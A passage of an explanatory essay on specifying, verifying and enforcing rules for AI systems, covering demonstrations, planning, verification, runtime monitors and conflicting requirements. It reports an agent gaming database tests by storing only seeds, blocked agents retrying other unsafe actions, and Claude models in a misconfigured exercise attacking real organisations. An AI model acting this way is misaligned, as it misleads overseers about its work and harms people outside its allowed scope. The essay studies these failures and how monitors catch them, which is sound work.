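The simulated learner is DISS, the search method that looks for surprising moves in demonstrations. The algorithm starts with two ordinary demonstrations and uses DISS to find other specifications that could explain them. It adds the most probable of these to a list of rivals, then searches for two new demonstrations that would be unsurprising under φ but surprising under the rivals. It repeats this up to three times.

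Vazquez-Chanlatte tested the results on 250 people online. One group saw pedagogic demonstrations, and a comparison group saw ordinary ones. For each of five tasks, participants watched two demonstrations, described the robot's rules, and labelled five sequences of colours as good or bad.

Pedagogic demonstrations raised scores for two tasks with a conditional rule like the drying rule, but made no significant difference for the two tasks that only listed colours to visit or avoid. Results were mixed for the fifth task, in which either of two colours triggered the same requirement, and Vazquez-Chanlatte argues that two demonstrations were too few to teach it. The thesis plots average scores on an axis marked from 50%, the score expected from guessing, to 70%, so even people who saw pedagogic demonstrations seem to have mislabelled many sequences.

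An informative demonstration can also be confusing. The algorithm might make the robot pace back and forth near a colour to emphasise that the robot never enters it, and a person watching could conclude that the robot is lost.

The study measured whether people could learn a correct specification that they had no prior opinion about, but Premise 4 requires them to notice when a specification differs from what they already have in mind. Pedagogic demonstrations might also help with this. If a learned specification lacked the drying rule, a run from the water straight to a charger would distinguish it from the correct one, and the user could object. But the algorithm would favor that run only if the alternatives its simulated learner considers include a specification with the drying rule.

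## What follows when a system satisfies its specification

Suppose the grid robot's operator and the company with the untidy servers have each confirmed that a learned specification matches what they meant. Premise 5 is that engineers can then build a system to satisfy the specification, prove that a system satisfies it, or check the system while it runs. A planner can compute the agent's behaviour directly from the specification. If nobody knows exactly how the world responds to the agent's actions, a training algorithm can instead reward the agent for satisfying the specification. Engineers can also prove in advance that a finished program satisfies it, or have a monitor block any action that would violate it. These guarantees differ considerably in strength, and all of them depend on assumptions that the specification doesn't include.

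### Planning with a map and an automaton

The first option, which researchers call *synthesis*, requires a model of what each action does. For the grid robot, the planner tracks the robot's tile and the state of the automaton that checks its task, and updates both after every move.

An example map has two rows of three tiles. The top row has an ordinary starting tile, a water tile and a charger. The bottom row has a lava tile, a drying tile and another ordinary tile. The planner begins with the pair "start, dry". It tries every possible move, updates the automaton with the label of the tile it reaches, and records each new pair.

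| Moves | New pairs of tile and automaton state |
|---|---|
| 0 | start, dry |
| 1 | water, wet; lava, Failed |
| 2 | start, wet; dryer, dry; charger, Failed |
| 3 | second ordinary tile, dry |
| 4 | charger, dry and charged |

The planner discards any pair that contains Failed. On the fourth move it reaches a pair that the automaton accepts, and the moves that led there are the plan: east, south, east, north. The charger appears twice in the table because the verdict depends on whether the robot is still wet when it arrives.

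Six tiles and five automaton states make at most 30 pairs, so the search always ends. If the second ordinary tile were lava, the planner would run out of new pairs without reaching an accepting one. This would prove, before the robot set off and got stuck, that no plan satisfies the specification on this map.

The resulting plan is certain to satisfy the specification if the map is accurate, the labels are right and every move works. If the robot sometimes slips, a fixed list of moves is not enough, and the planner has to choose an action for every pair the robot might end up in. It can either maximise the probability of success or plan for the worst case.

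### Planning from a learned automaton

*Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* plans for the worst case, using a learned automaton. In its main example, an underwater vehicle must visit a shipwreck and a school of fish, in either order, while avoiding coral reefs. Its operators prefer it to visit the wreck first. The researchers represent the task as a *probabilistic automaton*, which gives each transition a probability. Routes that demonstrators took more often get higher probabilities, so the automaton records preferences as well as the task.

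An engineer writes the safety rule by hand, and the learner then works in four steps:

1. It arranges the demonstrations in a tree, in which runs share a branch until they differ.
2. It runs each branch through the automaton for the safety rule and labels every point in the tree with the state that automaton has reached.
3. It merges points from which the demonstrations continue in similar ways, but only if they have the same safety label.
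4. It turns the number of demonstrations that took each transition into a probability.

Merging states lets the automaton accept runs that nobody demonstrated, and some of those runs could be unsafe. Suppose the rule is that the vehicle must leave a reef within one step of touching it. A learner that merged "has just touched coral" with "is in open water" might let the vehicle touch coral twice in a row. The labels prevent this merge. If no demonstration breaks the safety rule, the learned automaton provably can't accept a run that does.

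Learning the automaton first and deleting its unsafe transitions afterwards would be equally safe. However, the remaining probabilities would then have to be scaled up to sum to one, and they might no longer reflect what the demonstrators preferred.

The planning algorithm models the vehicle and the fish as players who take turns. It pairs each position in this game with a state of the learned automaton and works backwards from the pairs where the task is complete, which count as winning. An earlier pair is also winning if at least one move leads to a winning pair on the vehicle's turn, or if every move does on the fish's turn. If the fish could swim in circles forever and keep the vehicle from finishing, the algorithm finds that no strategy is guaranteed to work from that pair.

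The algorithm also works out the most energy that the fish can force each strategy to use, and the most they can make it depart from the operators' preferences. If one strategy limits these to 5 and 10, and another limits them to 10 and 5, neither is better on both counts, so the algorithm keeps both and a person chooses between them.

In the first test, the researchers generated 1,000 demonstrations from the true automaton. The learner recovered its exact structure, with every probability within 0.02 of the true value, and the planned route visited the wreck first. When they moved the fish into the vehicle's path, the same automaton produced a route that visited the fish first, which was also acceptable. A copied policy would probably have handled the change less well. But these demonstrations were much cleaner than those people give, so the test is weak evidence of how well the learning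 step would work with human operators.

The guarantee is that the vehicle will complete the *learned* task for any fish behavior the model allows. It does not cover currents missing from the map. Planning takes time polynomial in the size of the combined game, but the game can become very large when several things move independently. Learned automata help here because they are usually much smaller than the automaton for an LTLf formula, whose size can be doubly exponential in the formula's length. They are smaller because demonstrations contain only physically possible runs. On a new map, the learned automaton may therefore reject a sequence of events that the vehicle's operators would have accepted.

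### Training an agent to satisfy a formula

An agent without a map of its environment can learn by trial and error, with a reward for satisfying its specification. Bacchiani's experiments showed that this can work. But Yang, Littman and Carbin proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) that for most temporal-logic formulas about endless runs, no finite amount of practice guarantees a good result in every environment.

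This guarantee adapts the "probably approximately correct" guarantee for learned formulas to behaviour. A user picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The amount of practice it needs must grow at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

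A robot in a room with two buttons shows why this is impossible. One button opens a door to a charger, and the other opens a trapdoor into a pit the robot can't escape. Each press works with probability p and otherwise does nothing. The robot's task is F charger, "eventually reach a charger", but it doesn't know which button is which.

A robot that keeps pressing the right button will get to the charger sooner or later, however small p is. One that keeps pressing the wrong button will end up in the pit. But until something happens, the robot has no evidence about which is which, and the probability that N presses in training reveal anything is only

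1 − (1 − p)^N

If they reveal nothing, the robot can only guess. Yang and colleagues show that the number of trials therefore has to be at least

log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For a failure probability of 10%, this is about 1,600 trials if p is one in a thousand, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The robot isn't given p, so it can't determine when it has practised enough. A simulator that can start the robot from any state doesn't help, because the proof already covers that case.

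"Never enter the pit" is just as hard to learn as "eventually reach a charger". Yang and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for every formula that isn't *finitary*. A formula is finitary if some fixed number of steps is always enough to settle whether it holds. For finitary formulas, such as "be on a charger now and at the next step", they prove that the guarantee is achievable.

Setting a deadline changes the button problem, because the robot can then either probably learn which button is right or lose little by guessing wrong. Suppose the robot has to reach the charger within 100 steps and its user accepts a tolerance of 0.05. If p is below 0.0005, even the right button works within 100 steps less than 5% of the time, so a robot that guesses wrong is still within the tolerance. If p is 0.0005 or more, about 6,000 presses in training have at least a 95% chance of revealing which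 button is right.

A small risk of breaking a safety rule within the horizon can become large over a longer period. A robot that must stay out of the pit for 100 steps, and presses the wrong button when p is 0.0005, falls in about 5% of the time. Over 100 such shifts, the chance that it falls in at least once is over 99%. A user who wants safety over a year of work has to set the horizon to a year, and the robot needs more practice as the horizon grows.

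Switching from LTL to LTLf doesn't solve the problem by itself. LTLf traces are finite but can be any length, so someone still has to set a limit.

Engineers have other ways to recover a guarantee. If they know that no possible event in the environment has a probability below some minimum, they can calculate how much practice is enough. An algorithm can also report the best ε it achieved within its budget, although this may be 1, which gives the user no information. Or they can discount later steps, as ordinary reward functions do. Yang and colleagues expect discounted versions of temporal logic to be learnable, but somebody has to choose the discount factor, and much can depend on that choice, as the missing-charger example showed.

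The theorem doesn't mean that training usually fails. Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms on a version of the two-button problem, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The algorithm they report in detail learned the right action for every p, but needed far more samples as p fell. An engineer who sees an agent succeed in training has evidence that it learned its task in the situations it met. A guarantee requires either a deadline or some further knowledge of the environment.

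### Proving that software does not crash

Ordinary software doesn't have to be learned by trial and error, and engineers can examine all of its code. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and Theorem, which specialises in formal verification, used the language model Claude to prove that code from 123 open-source libraries doesn't crash under stated conditions. The project took a few weeks. Verification has historically taken experts years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

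The specifications came from existing *fuzz tests*, which run a program on a vast number of generated inputs and check for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs these tests on open-source libraries, and each test feeds its inputs to the library through a particular entry point. A test that checks whether the program finishes normally on the generated inputs becomes a specification if the requirement is extended to every input the program could receive.

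EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that, for each of 239 entry points and every input smaller than 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs in the language of Rocq, a proof checker, whose small core program checked them. Claude also patched the code where it had bugs. According to Anthropic, some of those bugs had gone undetected for years, even though the libraries were already being fuzzed.

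Nobody could read proofs of this length. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, puts them at 180 million lines, and Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the project at a billion. Kleppmann (2025) had argued in *Prediction* that proofs are an excellent job for language models because nobody has to read them. If a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again. People need to trust only the checker, which is a small program.

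They also need to trust that the proofs' assumptions hold. The proofs assume a RISC-V processor, a particular description of how Linux behaves, a fixed amount of memory, and a program that does one thing at a time. Most programs in use run on other processors. The same month, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) described a machine-checked proof covering everything that one x86 program does under Linux. x86 is far more common than RISC-V but notably harder to model, and the project needed expert guidance as well as AI models.

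Both projects prove things about compiled machine code rather than source code, so they don't have to assume that the compiler, which translates one into the other, has no bugs. Assumptions about supporting software do fail. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib. The fuzzing exposed a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the proof system. The verified program depended on this runtime, but the proof didn't cover it.

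### Why cheap proofs make specifications matter more

"Don't crash" is an unusually convenient specification because almost everyone wants it, it is the same for every library, and the tests already existed. But a decompression program that ignored its input and exited immediately would satisfy it.

Much of what people care about lies outside a system's specification. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes *logic bugs*, in which software breaks the unwritten rules of how it ought to work. These bugs rarely cause failures that automated tools detect. A program that sends one customer's invoice to another, for example, may run smoothly. Someone has to state the rule against this before anyone can prove that the program never breaks it.

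As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining work is deciding what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) give the example of a queue that several processes use at once. Before anyone can prove it correct, they have to decide whether "correct" means that it never corrupts memory, that items leave in the order they arrived, or that no process can block the others. They must also decide whether the computer can run out of memory. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still necessary, but their evidence comes mostly from other people's benchmarks.

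In one of their examples, a language model trained to formalise mathematics was given the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 45. The model wrote a formal statement in which x was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the statement is vacuously true and has a valid proof, even though the original claim is false. This is another case of vacuous satisfaction. In another study they cite, 89.5% of the mathematical statements an AI agent wrote were well formed, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning.

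The description of the system can also be wrong. Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a program that keeps data consistent across several computers. Claude produced essentially the textbook version of the algorithm Etcd uses, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code. Tolmach and Klaus report that, across leading AI models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for matching the real program.

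The recommended approach is to derive the model from the code by a fixed, preferably verified, translation. A check that takes less effort is to run the model and the program on the same inputs and compare the results. The Anthropic and Theorem project avoided much of this trouble by working directly on the compiled programs, though it still needed a description of the processor and the operating system.

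A formal model can be useful even if no one has reviewed it. Tolmach and Klaus mention an Anthropic engineer who had Claude formalise one of the company's own software packages, which led to 16 sets of fixes. The validity of each fix doesn't depend on whether the model was accurate, but a claim that no bugs remain does depend on the model and the specification.

Proofs like these would help the company with the untidy servers in a limited way. They could show that its backup program never crashes or, with a better specification, that the program always makes a complete copy. They would not show that the agent runs the backup program before it deletes a file, because the agent's choices come from a neural network and the October proofs were about conventional code.

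### Blocking actions during a run

The company could instead put a monitor between the agent and the servers. The monitor runs the automaton for the backup rule alongside the agent. Before any command takes effect, the monitor checks which state the automaton would enter and blocks the command if that state is Failed. It only has to store which files the agent has backed up.

If every command passes through the monitor, the labels are correct, and refusing a command is always harmless, then no run can violate the rule. This guarantee requires no knowledge of how the agent works. The last condition is easy to meet for deleting files, because leaving a file in place does no damage. It is much harder to meet for a car, because by the time the next action would cause a collision, there may be no action left that avoids one. The monitor therefore has to intervene earlier, and calculating how much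 earlier requires a model of the car.

A monitor can refuse a deletion, but it can't get the servers tidied. Dantas and colleagues therefore judge enforcement by the *safe success rate*:

safe success rate = (tasks completed correctly and without a violation) / (all tasks)

A system can block most unsafe actions and still complete few tasks safely. Dantas and colleagues review one study of agents that carried out transactions with software tools. Monitoring blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly. Blocked agents tended to try other unsafe actions instead of finding a safe way to finish.

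If an agent attempts ten unsafe actions during a task, and a monitor blocks each with an independent probability of 94%, the chance that the monitor blocks all ten is only 54%. An agent that keeps trying after being blocked makes more attempts, which lowers the chance further. Even if the monitor blocks every unsafe action, the agent may not finish the task.

The numbers deserve little weight. They come from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of the nine main claims in their survey the lowest certainty rating, meaning they expect further research to change the figures substantially. The 94% is also for an incomplete monitor, so it isn't evidence against a complete one enforcing an exact rule like the one about backups. But a refusal alone doesn't tell an agent what to do next, however accurate the monitor is.

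The survey still describes monitoring as the most mature way to enforce rules on language-model agents. In a study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by about 65%. Its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of behaviour, and Dantas and colleagues rank enforcing safety over whole plans among the most important open problems. Synthesis does this for the grid robot, since the planner rejects any first move that leaves no safe way to complete the task. The planner can do this because it has a map, but nobody has a comparable map of everything a language-model agent can do on a server.

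### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

The most ambitious version of premise 5 is to build such maps for advanced AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an AI system should come with three things. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model, and other people can check this proof. The six-tile grid is a small example, with the map as the world model, the automaton as the specification and the planner's search as the verifier.

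The guarantee can be probabilistic, for instance that the chance of a disaster is below some very small number. The world model can also include uncertainty about how the world works. A narrow system that controls a chemical plant might need only a model of the plant, but a system that can talk to people, run businesses or design molecules would need a much broader model.

Critics think the proposal fails here. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs are about symbols and give strong guarantees about the physical world only if the model of that world is accurate. For threats involving biology or human society, he doubts that anyone will soon have an accurate enough model, or enough data about the world's present state to use it. He also points out that a machine can change after it is proved safe, so people would have to keep inspecting it.

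Another objection is that AI won't be able to prove AI systems safe until it is already as powerful as the systems people wanted the proofs for. Chip designers have put enormous effort into proving their designs correct before manufacture, and whether a chip works is a much narrower question than whether an AI system is safe.

Ammann (2025), one of the proposal's co-authors, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the approach doesn't need a complete simulation of the world. A model can use cautious assumptions where knowledge is poor, and people can begin with limited uses where good models are possible. The verifier also doesn't necessarily have to analyze the neural network. If an AI system proposes a plan or software, the verifier can check the proposal without examining how the system arrived at it, much as Rocq's checker can check a proof without examining how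 Claude came up with it.

The 2026 results have weakened the objection about timing. In weeks, AI can now write proofs about real software on a scale that would have been impractical for human experts. The results do much less to answer Dickson's objection, because the world model in the no-crash proofs was a processor and an operating system, which people had designed and documented in detail. When AI models had to write their own descriptions of existing programs, the descriptions matched only about 46% of the time, even though such programs are far simpler than a hospital or a city.

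The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took up the idea in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple initially led. The plan was to use AI to help experts write world models and specifications, and a verified "gatekeeper" to let an AI system act only within them. The intended uses included electricity grids, which suit the approach because engineers already have good equations for power lines and generators, and instruments can check a specification such as "keep the frequency within these limits". An agent that answers a company's email is a much harder case because the effects of a message depend on how its reader responds.

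## Requirements that are hard to state in checkable form

According to Premise 6, a system that satisfies its specification behaves acceptably in the world. This can be false even when a learner has found a formula, its users have approved it and a monitor enforces it. The labels that the monitor reads may be wrong, or the formula may leave out something important. Two requirements may conflict, or the evidence may support several specifications. Some requirements, such as honesty, depend on judgements that nobody knows how to write as a formula.

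### Wrong labels

A monitor for the drying rule needs to know when the robot is wet. Suppose its water detector is wrong on 0.1% of steps and the errors are independent. The probability of at least one error in a run of 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

Reducing this to 1% would take a detector that errs about once in 100,000 steps.

A single detection error can reverse a verdict. If a detector registers a charger that isn't there, F charger counts as satisfied for the rest of the run. If it labels a shadow as lava, a run that avoided lava is judged to violate G ¬lava. In the drying rule, a falsely detected drying tile moves the automaton from Wet to Dry, and the monitor will then let the robot recharge while wet, even if every later label is correct.

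Alarms about rare events are especially unreliable. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, describe an agent in an office with 108 squares, two of which have coffee machines. Its coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, both on squares with a machine and on squares without one. When the sensor detects coffee, the probability that the agent is really at a machine is

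(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

because the other 106 squares produce so many false alarms. For an event that happens on one step in 10,000, as a serious accident might, only about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

The 63% figure assumes independent errors, which real detectors rarely have. A detector that labels a shiny floor as water will probably do so again in the next frame. If errors came in blocks of 100 steps, with the same average rate, only about 1% of 1,000-step runs would contain any, but each of those runs would have at least 100 wrong labels. Correlation also makes repeated checks less useful. A majority vote among three independent detectors would cut the chance of an error in 1,000 steps from 63% to 0.3%, but the vote doesn't help if all three mislabel the same shiny floor.

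*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how an agent can go wrong by treating repeated observations as independent evidence. A mining robot can't reliably distinguish gold from iron pyrite, which is worthless. It gives one square a 60% chance of containing gold, but the square contains pyrite. If the robot treats every dig there as fresh evidence, after five digs it will be 99% sure that it has gold, since 1 − 0.4^5 ≈ 0.99. One of the remedies the paper proposes is a model that estimates the automaton's state from the agent's whole history, so that it can account for five digs in one place being no better than one. Training the agent still requires the true rewards, so somebody has to know which rocks were gold.

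Parac and colleagues' method, Prob-IRM, learns the task itself from noisy labels. It converts each sensor reading into a probability and draws several traces from those probabilities, so a coffee machine that was detected with uncertainty appears in only some of them. A search program then looks for a small reward machine that fits the traces, penalizing each trace the machine gets wrong. In simulated tasks with various noise levels, agents using Prob-IRM did about as well as agents with hand-written machines.

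Prob-IRM has two limitations that matter for safety. It tolerates unreliable labels such as *wet*, but it assumes that the agent knows for certain when a run has ended and whether it succeeded, perhaps because a person is watching. Its search can also dismiss a real but rare event as noise. Parac and colleagues reduce this risk by generating extra examples from the machine that the agent has already learned, but this can protect a rare rule only after the agent has found it.

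Learning the propositions as well would remove the need for hand-built detectors. For measured quantities, this can be as simple as finding a threshold, such as the moisture reading above which something counts as *wet*. Shah and colleagues cite earlier methods that infer such conditions together with the formula. Neural networks can learn propositions from images. But a learned proposition is whatever feature best separates the examples. If every spill in the training data happened at night, the learner may produce a proposition that detects darkness instead of spills.

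*Harmed* is harder to learn than *wet* because the harm may not appear in the trace. An email that misleads a customer might cost them money weeks after the agent's run ends. A developer can substitute something measurable, such as the number of complaints, but an agent can reduce that number by making the complaint form hard to find.

Where a direct test exists, engineers can use it to define the proposition. The company with the untidy servers could restore each backup to a spare disk and compare it with the original before marking the file as *backed up*. This would catch the empty backup but not every failure, because the test depends on assumptions about the equipment it uses. For example, some proofs that a program will survive a crash assume more about when data is safely written than the storage device guarantees (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026, *Reality Is the Final Verifier*).

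They also describe a more serious labelling error. Anthropic was testing Claude models on hacking exercises and told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access. They did have access, because a partner had misconfigured the test environment. In three of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, models got into the real systems of three organisations and carried on as if those systems were part of the exercise. A rule that allowed attacks only on simulated targets would not have prevented this if targets had been labelled "simulated" on the basis of the same instructions.

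### The database that stopped storing data

A specification permits whatever it leaves out. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) provides an example with Jitskit, a pipeline in which AI agents write a complete database to order. The databases are key-value stores, which save a value under a key and return it on request. The agents repeatedly redesign the program to make it faster, and tests check that it still returns the right values.

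After about 12 rounds without progress, the speed on one standard benchmark jumped roughly sixfold. A surprised reviewer read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that reads data. The benchmark computes each value from the key and a small seed. The agent had noticed this, so its database kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value whenever the benchmark read it. The database returned the correct bytes and passed the tests, but it no longer stored the values.

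Krentsel and colleagues, some of whom were on the original team, attribute the failure to two gaps. A *requirement gap* exists when a written specification leaves out or misstates something its authors wanted. In this case, nobody had written that the database must keep whatever its users give it. They also describe a *model gap* between assumed and real conditions, which arose here because the test values were predictable and real data isn't.

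The first half of that diagnosis is debatable. An example specification in the original paper says that a read must return the last value written. If this applies to every possible value, it already requires storage. A 16-byte seed can take only 2^128 values, while there are 2^800 possible values of 100 bytes, the size in that example, so nearly all of them would be lost. An attempt to prove the requirement for every value would have failed. The tests checked only values that the benchmark could generate, so the case is stronger evidence against narrow tests than against formal specifications.

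In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, the specification more clearly omitted a requirement. They gave an agent a memory budget of 8 GB, and its first working database used all 8 GB before handling any requests, then ran out of memory within 30 seconds. The specification's author had assumed that any reasonable design would leave some memory free. A proof that the database stayed within its budget when idle would have been valid but useless. After the researchers added a field for spare memory, the same agent left about 15% free.

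To catch such problems earlier, Jitskit uses a separate auditor agent that checks the code for suspicious shortcuts every few rounds and writes new tests to block them. The researchers also recommend putting hidden randomness into the test data and restarting the database to check that its contents survive. With the auditor, Jitskit produced databases that passed all their tests for all 18 specifications, and each was faster than the best existing system the researchers tried.

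The auditor can find only the omissions that it recognises as wrong. Krentsel and colleagues warn that extra reviewers who work from the same incomplete documents may share blind spots. The human reviewer found the missing storage because a sixfold improvement looked implausible, and might not have looked so closely at a gain of 10%.

### Why nobody can list everything

Krentsel and colleagues argue that, for a system operating in an open, changing world, it is generally impossible to certify that the requirement gap is closed. People know more than they can state, and often recognise bad behaviour only when they see it. They also change their minds. For example, after an agent pays out a large refund, a manager may decide that such refunds need human approval. Recording a verdict on every possible run would require a complete description of the world. A model that predicted people's verdicts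 could match all the recorded ones and still be wrong about a new case.

The argument doesn't apply to tightly bounded tasks. An adder for 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and "return the sum, modulo 256" specifies the correct output for each. But this specification covers only the arithmetic, so a chip that added correctly but overheated would satisfy it.

An existing program can also supply requirements that nobody has written down. Engineers who want a faster version of an old database can require the new version to behave like the old one, which settles many details that a new specification might omit. This requirement also preserves the old version's bugs. Unless someone proves that the two programs are equivalent, any difference that the tests don't exercise will go unnoticed.

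Asking users better questions may help too. *Beyond Code* (2026), a Computing Research Association report, recommends research into systems that question users to bring out their implicit assumptions. Roy and Huang's learner can't ask about anything its propositions leave out, but a person who looks at a complete run may still notice it.

### Default rules against side effects

Another way to handle omitted requirements is a default rule that the agent should do its task and otherwise change as little as possible. A robot fetching coffee would then avoid breaking a vase even if nobody had mentioned vases.

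The rule needs a definition of change. If the agent compares the world with how it was at the start, it has a reason to stop other people from changing things. An agent managing a server might undo a colleague's edits because they changed the disk. The agent can avoid this by comparing the world with what would have happened if it had done nothing, but that can give it a reason to undo its own good work. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind illustrated this with an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so after collecting the reward, the agent puts it back on the belt.

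Krakovna and colleagues avoided that behaviour by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. They penalised the agent according to how many situations it could no longer reach, or could reach less easily. The agent is penalised for breaking a vase because no later action can restore it. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a related penalty on changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals. These goals can even be chosen at random.

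Both penalties protect some things that nobody thought to list, but someone has to choose how much weight to give them. If the penalty is too small, the agent will break the vase when the coffee is worth enough, and if it is too large, the agent won't fetch the coffee. Specifications were supposed to remove this trade-off. Some tasks also require large effects, such as permanently deleting files that the company must not keep.

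A default rule against side effects would have done little about the database either, because the agent failed to do something the task required rather than damaging something outside it. Such a rule favours doing less, so it doesn't protect against omissions.

### Requirements that conflict

Adding the missing requirements can introduce conflicts. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a service that must encrypt every request and meet a strict time limit, with no stated priority between the two. If encryption takes too long, no trace satisfies both requirements. A planner can report the conflict and stop, but a car in traffic must still choose an action.

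In 2019, Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed *rulebooks* for self-driving cars. Each rule gives every possible course of driving a score of zero if it complies and a higher number the more it violates the rule. The rulebook also ranks some rules above others. If r(x) is the violation score that rule r gives to x, then x is at least as good as y when

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

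So a car may do worse on one rule only if this helps it do better on a more important one.

Suppose a van has broken down and its driver is standing beside it. The car can wait, cross a solid line to pass at a safe distance, or squeeze past without crossing. The numbers here are invented.

| Option | Too close to a person by | Over the line by | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 30 minutes |
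| Cross the line | 0 | 0.8 m | 0 |
| Squeeze past | 0.5 m | 0 | 0 |

If the rule about people ranks highest, followed by the line and then the delay, the car waits. The main attraction of a strict ranking is that the car never endangers the driver to save time, however long the delay. But the car would also wait 30 minutes to avoid crossing the line by a centimetre, which most people would not accept. Most would also reject swapping the last two rules, because the car would then cross the line to save one second.

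Engineers can fix this by ranking a new rule, "don't wait more than two minutes", above the rule about the line. The car then crosses the line if it expects a longer wait and otherwise stays put. Somebody has to choose the two minutes, so the trade-off remains, but people can now see and discuss it. This is useful to a regulator, who would learn much less from a weighted sum.

Because violations can be more or less severe, a rulebook can also rank bad options. For example, it can still rank braking above not braking when a car can no longer avoid a collision.

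A rulebook may leave some rules unranked. If nobody has ranked the rule against crossing the line relative to the rule against delay, waiting and crossing are incomparable, and a government or manufacturer can decide the ranking later. This is convenient when countries have different customs, but the car still has to choose between waiting and crossing until the ranking is decided.

Choosing an ordering does not resolve disagreement about which ordering is right. A cyclist and a delivery company may both understand the table and still rank its last two columns differently. More demonstrations would show a learner how each wants the car to drive, but not whose preference should prevail.

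### Planning with several plausible specifications

When a learner is uncertain, there may be one right specification that the evidence has not yet identified. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, let an agent plan with a probability distribution over formulas instead of choosing one and discarding the rest. They describe four criteria for what the agent should try to do:

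- **Most likely:** satisfy the most probable formula and ignore the others.
- **Maximum coverage:** satisfy as many formulas as possible, whatever their probabilities.
- **Minimum regret:** satisfy formulas with as much total probability as possible.
- **Chance constrained:** choose a risk δ, keep the most probable formulas until their probabilities add up to at least 1 − δ, and apply minimum regret to those.

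A run scores 1 for each formula it satisfies and −1 for each formula it violates. Under the minimum regret criterion, the agent multiplies each score by the formula's probability and adds the results. If the satisfied formulas have a total probability of p, the sum is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Maximising the sum therefore maximises the probability that the run satisfies the true specification, provided that specification is one of the formulas.

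For example, the server company's logs might support three rules about an old file. Each rule requires the agent to delete the file eventually, so an agent that does nothing violates all three.

- φ₁, with probability 0.6: back the file up first.
- φ₂, with probability 0.3: back it up and get the owner's approval first.
- φ₃, with probability 0.1: back it up and wait 30 days first.

| Before deleting, the agent | Most likely | Maximum coverage | Minimum regret | Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 |
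|---|---|---|---|---|
| backs up | 1 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| backs up and asks | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| backs up, asks and waits | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.9 |

Under the "most likely" criterion, all three options score the same, so an agent in a hurry will just make a backup, which has a 40% chance of breaking the true rule. Maximum coverage and minimum regret both lead the agent to take every precaution. With a risk of 0.1, the agent drops φ₃ and has no reason to wait, and with a risk of 0.4 it would also drop φ₂.

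The criteria can also select different actions when the formulas conflict. Suppose the file is an old customer record and the probabilities are the same, but φ₁ requires the agent to delete it, φ₂ to keep it, and φ₃ to keep it in encrypted form. Keeping an encrypted copy satisfies both φ₂ and φ₃, so maximum coverage selects it. Minimum regret selects deletion, which scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, while the encrypted copy scores −0.2.

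Shah and colleagues recommend maximum coverage when each formula comes from a different expert, and minimum regret when a learner inferred the formulas from demonstrations. This distinction is sensible because two experts who want to keep the record should each count, while a learner may produce two versions of one idea, and counting both would give that idea extra weight. But maximum coverage only counts the experts, without accounting for who has the authority to decide or how much each of them would mind being overruled.

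None of the criteria weights mistakes by how much damage they do. If wrongly deleting the record does ten times as much damage as wrongly keeping it, the expected damage is 0.4 × 10 = 4 for deletion and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for keeping an encrypted copy. The agent should therefore keep the copy, but under minimum regret it would delete the record. The company could add damage estimates to the calculation, but it would then have to choose the kind of numbers that make reward functions hard to design. It would often be easier for the agent to ask.

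Shah and colleagues tested their approach on a robot arm that set a table with eight pieces. They used the formulas inferred from 30 demonstrations because that number left the most uncertainty. The true specification was the fourth most probable of the 25 candidates. The most probable one lacked a rule about the order of the pieces.

| Criterion | Formulas used | Rule violations in 20 robot runs | Rule violations in 20,000 simulated runs |
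|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 8 | 10,080 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
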